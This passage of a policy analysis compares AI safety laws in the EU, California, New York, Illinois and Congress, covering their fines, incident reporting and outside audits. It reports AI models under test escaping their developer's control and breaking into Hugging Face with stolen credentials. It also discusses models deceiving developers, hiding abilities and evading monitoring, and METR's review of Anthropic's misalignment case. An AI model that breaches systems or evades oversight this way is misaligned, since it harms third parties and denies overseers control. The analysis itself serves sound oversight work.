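Developers that release their models under a free and open-source licence are normally exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements. Article 53 excludes models with systemic risk from this exemption, so a company can't avoid the safety duties by releasing its weights. The Act therefore formally covers the largest open models from Meta and the Chinese labs.

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of these models, so the power to block a release in urgent cases is especially important. To use it, the Commission would have to know about the danger in time, and the notification rule helps only if the developer obeys it.

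Later changes to an open model are another weak point. According to the FAQ, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission set the threshold this high to protect small businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes. But removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so someone who did so would have none of the original developer's duties.

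### Staff, expertise and pressure from Washington

The AI Office has few people to check the developers' answers. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

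Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The AI Office can call on a 60-member scientific panel, which held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control. The Commission can also hire other evaluators, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with AI developers in at least the past year. This protects the evaluators' independence, but because AI labs are major customers for this kind of testing, it also shrinks a pool that Christoph already considers small. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models. For now, some access to models still depends on developers volunteering it. Anthropic, for example, offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

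A small staff can still do a lot if it concentrates on the few developers with the most capable models, as Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI urged in Soares's July article. Developers' employees can also report violations to the office through a confidential whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer. These reports and complaints raise p, the chance that the Commission catches a violation, without requiring more inspectors.

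Political pressure could keep the Commission from using what it learns. When it announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. If threatened with tariffs, European governments could decide that a justified fine is too expensive.

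The EU has also postponed parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU did not change the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission sent its first requests only weeks after Trump's threat.

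### Keeping a product out of Europe

Companies have withheld or delayed AI products in Europe several times, though the best-known cases came before the Act's duties for models began to apply. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but launched it in the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that Google had not given it enough information about privacy. In June 2024 Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, arguing that the Digital Markets Act would force it to open its devices to rivals in ways that endangered users' privacy and security. The features reached European iPhones the following spring.

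Meta went further in July 2024, announcing that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", and the underlying dispute was about training on Europeans' data. Meta then wrote the exclusion into the models' licences. These decisions show that developers are willing to leave Europe out, but they did so because of privacy and competition law rather than safety testing. American export controls can also deprive Europeans of a model, as those on Anthropic showed in June 2026.

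Instead of complying or leaving Europe, a company can usually delay one model's release there for a few months, which costs it only that model's European sales during the delay. Europeans may get a safer product if the company spends the time on testing, but the untested version is already running everywhere else. Leaving Europe entirely is far less attractive to a developer with large European sales, because the maximum fine is 3% of one year's worldwide turnover, whereas leaving costs all European profits every year.

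### Wide reach, uncertain force

The Act arguably reaches developers that would rather not cooperate better than any other lever so far. Meta must meet the Act's duties while it offers an advanced model in Europe, even if it declines to sign the code. The Commission has already sent questions to Chinese companies that would never have been invited to sign the White House accord, which covers six signatories. The Act also binds a developer's competitors in the same market, which makes complying less of a competitive disadvantage. The Commission enforces these rules itself, which avoids the uneven enforcement by 27 national authorities that has slowed EU data protection law.

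Whether the Act changes what developers do is much less certain. As with the Biden-era commitments, the companies that signed the code may only be doing what they would have done anyway. Better evidence would be a reluctant developer adopting a burdensome practice because the AI Office insisted. The Commission has announced no such case, though four months is a short time to expect one. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but none of its early cases under that law produced a fine in the first year.

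The planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would test some of this, but both companies signed the code and disclosed the incidents themselves, so the cases will reveal little about how to deal with a developer that refuses to talk. If a court found that the research exemption covered the escapes, the Commission would have much less power over dangerous tests inside a lab. It could still question a developer about the models it sells, but might have to wait until the next model reached the market to ask about that one.

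## Transparency mandates in California and New York

California and New York let large developers judge whether their own testing is adequate, whereas the European Commission can tell a developer that it is not. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and state law makes it illegal to keep the framework secret, break it or mislead people about it. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

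This approach makes a voluntary promise binding without requiring the state to decide what a good promise would be. It was also a political compromise. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53 in September 2025. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now says that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

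### California's duties, and who owes them

SB 53 defines two classes of companies, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer, which has stricter duties, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that threshold, so xAI can't avoid the stricter duties by keeping its own sales low while SpaceX owns it.

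| Duty | Who owes it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish any material change within 30 days |
| Publish a basic transparency report on a model | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and their results | Large developers | In the same report |
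| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |
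| Refrain from silencing or punishing certain whistleblowers | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for those whistleblowers | Large developers | Update the person who made the report monthly |

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased weights. It is meant to manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from one of three sources: expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's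 or user's control.

The basic transparency report is far less demanding. It lists the developer's website and contact details, along with the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and use restrictions, none of which shows whether the model is dangerous. Large developers must also report what their risk assessments found and how much outsiders took part. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a new model, so the requirement adds little work for those companies.

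The duty to assess internal use is more ambitious because it covers unreleased models. For example, the framework must address the risk that a model used in-house will evade the company's oversight. The EU's authority over such models is legally uncertain. But California receives only a summary of the assessments the developer chooses to make, and the public doesn't see the summary.

California's whistleblower rules protect only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a cover-up would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. If a covered employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove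 by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that covered employees can sue the developer themselves, whereas private parties cannot sue it for breaking the law's other rules.

Only the attorney general can enforce those other rules, by asking a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under SB 53. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), for example, has no product and therefore no release to report on. If its revenue is below $500 million, it also needs no framework. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, but the only legal consequence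 it could face under SB 53 is a lawsuit from an employee it had punished for speaking up.

SB 53 also doesn't cover a lab that trains a very capable model with less than 10^26 operations. The EU can add such a model to its list, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend that legislators change the definition. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

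### What New York adds

New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act, which allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version, which copies most of California's definitions and duties, on March 27, 2026.

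Several differences remain. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Again, only large developers face these fines, and only the attorney general can seek them. In New York, a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while in California it need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. A court might read the New York wording as more demanding.

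A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will pay for it. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement that identifies its offices, major owners and contacts. This requirement somewhat resembles a licence, except that the office cannot reject a statement on safety grounds. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

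The office's power to write rules may matter more than any of these differences. It can add reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports there, has no comparable general power. DWT, a law firm, points out that New York's financial regulator has been a leader in cybersecurity enforcement for almost a decade and may seek the same role in AI.

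### Fines against a $100 million delay

Suppose a developer's framework promises a test that would delay a release at a cost (C) of $100 million. Leaving aside lost customers and other indirect losses (R in the earlier model), the expected cost of breaking the promise is pS, the chance of punishment multiplied by the fine. The fine would deter a purely profit-driven developer only if p is greater than C/S.

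For scale, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, or $1 million about every twelve minutes. The table compares the states' fines with the EU's maximum of 3%. It includes RAISE Act 2.0, a bill now before New York's legislature. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes the bill, which would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones.

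| Maximum fine | S (millions of dollars) | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh a $100 million delay |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | 1 | 10,000% |
| RAISE Act, a repeat violation | 3 | 3,333% |
| RAISE Act as first passed, a repeat violation | 30 | 333% |
| Proposed RAISE Act 2.0, a repeat violation lasting 30 days | 90 | 111% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of Anthropic's nine-month revenue | 996 | 10% |

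Only the EU's fine could outweigh the delay, even if punishment were certain. If California punished every violation with the maximum fine, a developer would still save money by breaking any single promise that cost more than $1 million to keep. Under the proposed daily fines, the expected total for a repeat violation would pass $100 million on the 34th day if punishment were certain, or on the 67th if the chance of punishment were 50%.

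The comparison makes the state laws look weaker than they are, partly because a developer can commit more than one violation at a time. For instance, skipping a promised test, publishing a report that doesn't disclose this, and telling customers that the test took place might count as three violations. But neither statute defines how to count violations, and a developer would need to commit a hundred to owe $100 million in California.

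A developer could lose more from damage to its reputation. If the attorney general proved that a company had lied about a catastrophic risk, some customers would probably leave, and a loss of 1% of Anthropic's nine-month revenue would be $332 million. The published documents could also help people who sue later over actual harm, because a framework records which dangers a developer foresaw and what it promised to do about them. Neither state lets people sue for a breach of the transparency law itself.

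It is less clear whether a court could order a developer to stop, though an order to withdraw a major model for a month would hurt a developer far more than the fine. SB 53 provides for injunctions in whistleblower cases but doesn't mention them for other violations. They may still be available under California's unfair competition law, which lets the attorney general ask a court to halt unlawful business practices, because SB 53's duties add to those under other laws.

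The law also lets a developer rewrite a promise, which is cheaper than breaking it. A developer that finds a test too expensive can legally remove it from the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Depending on when it makes the change, the public might not learn of it until after the model's release. The fine therefore mostly deters lying, carelessness and failure to publish. Avoiding these costs little, so $1 million may be enough to deter them. Whether a developer keeps a promise that costs $100 million to fulfill depends on how much it minds withdrawing the promise in public.

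### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first known allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

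OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

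SB 53 made this a legal question as well as an argument about whether a company had kept its word. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. SB 53 excuses a false statement that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known so far.

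The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 essentially requires only "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. The episode also shows developers that precise promises are risky, because a company that had never mentioned safeguards against deception could not have faced this complaint.

Companies can also limit which of their promises become binding. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its older, better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Separating the two clarifies the company's legal obligations to the state, but the attorney general may be unable to enforce anything that appears only in the voluntary policy. Misleading the public about that policy could still break the law.

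There is some evidence of a developer accepting a serious setback to meet its own standards. In August, OpenAI announced that a coming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". SB 53 may have contributed to the decision to pause, but a more obvious reason is that OpenAI's models had broken into another company the month before.

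### Break-ins that nobody had to report

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21, 2026. The models being tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. They used stolen credentials and software flaws. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

This was close to what legislators had feared, since models had carried out a cyberattack without human direction and escaped their developer's control. Yet the state said that the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho. The statute has four categories of critical safety incident:

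| Category in SB 53 | Application to the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | No one was hurt, and the target was another company's data |
| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | The conduct fits the definition, but the harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or a billion dollars |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no one was hurt |
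| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last category offers the best case for a report because it doesn't require an injury. The models got around OpenAI's controls, and an agent that can break into a well-defended company might well show an increased risk. But the clause requires "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", and exploiting a flaw in a server is not obviously deception. The clause also excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, though not an attack on a third party's servers. The state's reading is therefore defensible, even if the result seems odd for a law about catastrophic risk.

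The three cases that Anthropic found in its own test records raise the same problem, since they caused no deaths, injuries or enormous losses. Under California's definition, a developer whose models attacked dozens of companies could have nothing to report unless someone was hurt, the damage was catastrophic or a model had deceived the developer.

Legislators created this gap deliberately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an amendment to the bill limited certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. There is a reasonable case for this limit, since developers see many small failures in testing, and a state office that received reports of them all might miss the important one. But other dangerous industries learn a great deal from near misses. Airlines, for instance, report close calls as well as crashes. The Hugging Face break-in did little lasting damage,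 but it revealed a weakness in how a leading lab contained its models.

The state may still have learned of the break-in through another SB 53 requirement. If running a test counts as internal use of a model, and OpenAI reassessed the catastrophic risk from its internal use after the break-in, it had to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of that assessment. The summary would be confidential and could arrive months later. The public learned of the break-in from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

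New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because the RAISE Act uses the same four categories. Its new office could perhaps require reports of near misses through rulemaking. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the European reporting duty also depends on one uncertain definition, and notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

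In late August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models "under training or evaluation" for behavior that could breach a third party's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Both changes would make SB 53 require specific practices instead of just disclosure, but neither would by itself expand the list of incidents developers must report.

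The request was a change for OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Diario TI is more cautious, because the letter OpenAI sent Newsom that August asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones and did not name the bill. Darren Kimura, a technology executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, suggested that large companies could absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than their competitors. That would give OpenAI a commercial reason to support a mandate. It had already paid for better monitoring, so a law that imposed the same expense on its rivals would remove a disadvantage.

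On September 4, the legislators who wrote the state laws, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, responded by urging the leading labs to negotiate a voluntary pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that AI would probably advance faster than "the current speed of government action". They added that the pact should not replace legislation.

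### Following a weak framework perfectly

Even perfect compliance with SB 53 might not make a model much safer. The law specifies which subjects a framework must address but not how well the developer must handle them. A company could set its danger threshold so high that no model ever reached it, promise only "appropriate" safeguards beyond that point, and publish everything on time. Many of the voluntary frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were already vague. SB 53 gives companies another reason to be vague, since they can now be fined for breaking a clear promise but not for declining to make one.

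*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It describes an evidence dilemma in which legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave society unprepared for a serious danger. Because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards and makes them disclose information that legislators can use to write better rules later.

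*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the state laws and similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The gap in the EU's fixed threshold for modified models partly supports this reasoning.

The Carnegie argument is persuasive for frameworks and transparency reports. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because it could compare OpenAI's published framework with a published safety report. If several companies defend themselves by calling their own wording ambiguous, legislators will know which terms to define. The argument is weaker for incidents. The most informative failures of 2026 did not have to be reported, so lawmakers learned about them from the companies' voluntary statements. Incident reports submitted to California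 are exempt from its public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027. The state can pass the full reports to legislators, but outside researchers won't see them.

Verification is also weak. Ziosi and colleagues say that the approach lets government bodies check what companies claim, but SB 53 includes no power to test models or inspect labs, a power the EU gave the Commission. They acknowledge that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, so they have a stake in the matter, but a company or an agency would have little reason to invent these criticisms.

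The stronger rules that the report anticipates are already under discussion in New York. A New York State Senate bill from May 2026 would require the new office to issue regulations by July 2028 that set minimum standards for frameworks. That would answer the objection, because a developer could no longer satisfy the law with an empty plan. RAISE Act 2.0 would make a senior officer certify a company's filings and require quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out. It would also extend the law to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. SSI has raised about eight times that amount, so it could fall under the law even without selling anything.

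Neither bill has become law, and the federal government may block both. DWT warns that the California and New York statutes could be prime targets of the Trump administration's effort to override state AI laws. States have begun to address the lack of verification. Illinois has ordered large developers to undergo outside audits, and California has set standards for AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

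## Mandatory outside audits and the dispute over federal law

An audit can supply the verification that the California and New York laws lack. An outside auditor with access to the company's records checks whether staff follow the safety framework. A good auditor also judges whether the framework is adequate, which matters because the state laws allow weak ones.

### Auditing a company instead of a model

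*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out a detailed plan for such audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because testing a single model can miss dangers in how the company stores, uses and supervises its systems. For example, an audit limited to OpenAI's products might have missed the weak containment that let its models break into Hugging Face during a test.

The plan defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Under it, every frontier developer should reach AAL-1, the lowest, and those closest to the state of the art should soon reach AAL-2. At the lower levels, an auditor can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. An AAL-2 audit relies less on the company's own claims and covers risks across the organization, so the auditor needs more confidential information. Depending on the audit, that could include a model's internals, the training process, records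 of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, only a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

A change to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions no longer apply. They also propose reviewing a company after major releases and serious incidents, so an annual audit would fall well short of what they recommend.

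Auditors also need a reason to be strict with the companies that pay them. The plan calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditing firms. It would also create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that Congress set up after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

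Voluntary audits could spread by themselves only if customers cared about the risks the auditor examines. Once the safest companies had passed an audit, those customers would suspect that the others had something to hide. But the developer with the most to hide also has the most to gain from refusing. Brundage and colleagues list stronger incentives among the most urgent needs and ask governments to make audits part of public procurement.

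### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments. They show how much an outside reviewer can add and how much that depends on the company's cooperation.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models could cause catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developer did not intend) only if several unlikely things happened together. It says that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from other kinds. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's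 Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test the models or inspect the company's systems for this review. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

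That last finding is the clearest case of an audit adding something to disclosure, because anyone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable an impression. METR's reason for agreeing also matters. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the reassurance weakens with each more capable model, even if the company's precautions stay the same.

In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for the survey to provide much evidence about the risk. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own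 tests.

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and model design details. In November, METR published a separate, high-access study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, alongside its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the review, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had by then crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

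According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic then redacted the most important data, which it said could help competitors, so outsiders could not check much of the evidence. During the project, one of the study's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to step aside, and it takes no money from AI labs.

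Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish unflattering conclusions. But it chose the auditor and set the terms, and it could decline to invite METR back. No official had to act when METR called the company's evidence inadequate, and a developer that never gave METR access would have received no such criticism. The White House accord has a similar weakness, since each signatory chooses the auditor it promised to hire.

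### Audits that a developer cannot refuse

Illinois was the first state to make regular audits compulsory. SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft from June, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes. The two versions differ most in what auditors would judge and how long the rules would last.

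| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| Companies audited | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | "Large" developers: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. "Very large" developers: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| What auditors judge | Compliance with the framework | Compliance at all large developers, and adequacy at very large ones |
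| Frequency | Every six months | Yearly for compliance, at least every six months for adequacy |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| State laws | A three-year freeze on laws about how companies build models | A ban on "new substantive obligations" in three areas |
| Expiry | After three years, unless Congress renews the rules | None |

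The yearly compliance audit resembles a financial one. The developer hires a third party and can pay it, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can demand whatever records, staff interviews and system access it reasonably needs. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

An independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by an official in the Commerce Department, would assess adequacy. It would examine internal use of models as well as public releases. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad result. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether the proposed fixes were enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic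 risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The bill would also close some gaps in the state laws. It counts any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours. The government would set minimum standards for frameworks, which California does not do.

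Daily fines would increase the penalties only gradually. Even if punishment were certain, a fine of $1 million a day for one continuing violation would take 100 days to match the $100 million cost of delay in the earlier example. A court order could hurt the developer much sooner, and the bill expressly allows the attorney general to seek one.

### How much a verifier could prove

The test for adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a hypothetical model with $300 billion of expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $200 billion. If the chance were 2%, the expected damage would be $400 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can currently measure such a chance precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%. The test also lets benefits to the developer's customers offset dangers to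 everyone else.

METR's October review shows how hard this standard would be to apply. METR believed the risk was low but thought Anthropic had not shown it. An IVO in that position would have to decide whether to pass the company on the IVO's own best guess or fail it for lack of proof. The bill requires mitigation adequate to "ensure" that benefits exceed risks, which might favour failing the company, but the government's regulations would probably have to settle the question.

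The bill itself also doesn't fine a developer for rejecting an IVO's advice. The developer must describe what it will do, and it faces penalties if it doesn't respond or materially misrepresents its actions. The Commerce Department would write rules on when corrective action is required. Without strong rules, a developer could decline an expensive recommendation and accept a critical opinion on file, unless the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order.

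An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would discourage leniency but might also encourage long lists of defensive recommendations. Injured people could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct. Fathom, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that competition between licensed verifiers would improve testing methods faster than a fixed legal test could. But developers would choose and pay their own IVOs, so IVOs might also compete to please developers. The bill only partly addresses this, through conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly government report on the market.

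Some capable labs would escape the audits. A company must meet both the revenue and the spending threshold, so if Safe Superintelligence sold nothing, it could spend billions on a frontier model without needing an audit. Interest on its cash might still put it over the $50 million revenue threshold, since the bill does not define revenue. The government could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, so a lab that found a much more efficient way to train would remain outside the law.

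### A ceiling or a floor

A federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. Under Section 9(b) of the bill as introduced, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits, or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

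The word "new" could refer only to duties created after the bill's passage, or to any duty that federal law does not impose. The word "enforce" favours the broader reading, because a state can enforce only a law it already has. On that reading, the bill could block the Illinois audits before they began. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they fall outside the three areas. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, set terms for their own purchases, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

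The ban on state laws covers more companies than the federal duties do. Section 9 applies to anyone who builds an AI model, while the duties begin at 10^26 computing operations. Congress would not require a safety framework for a highly capable model trained with less computing power, and states could not require one either. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would also conflict with the ban.

State officials would keep some power, because any state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue for the federal fines. For a breach lasting 30 days, California could seek up to $30 million under the federal bill, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. The July version could therefore give a state more enforcement power over the largest developers while preventing it from imposing stricter rules than Congress had chosen.

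On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a bill that would set a minimum for state rules instead of a maximum. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that more protective state laws would survive, though Trahan has not released the full text. Illinois could then keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones, and New York could set tougher standards for frameworks. A developer would have to satisfy the stricter rule on each point, and a weakly enforced federal law would do less damage.

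A federal floor would still lead to lawsuits over which rule is more protective. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is plainly weaker than the federal 72 hours. The comparison is harder if a state requires more thorough audits less often, or covers more companies and imposes lower fines. The wording of the final text will matter a great deal, because if courts compare whole laws instead of individual duties, one weak clause could expose the rest of a state's law to preemption.

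### The executive order against state laws

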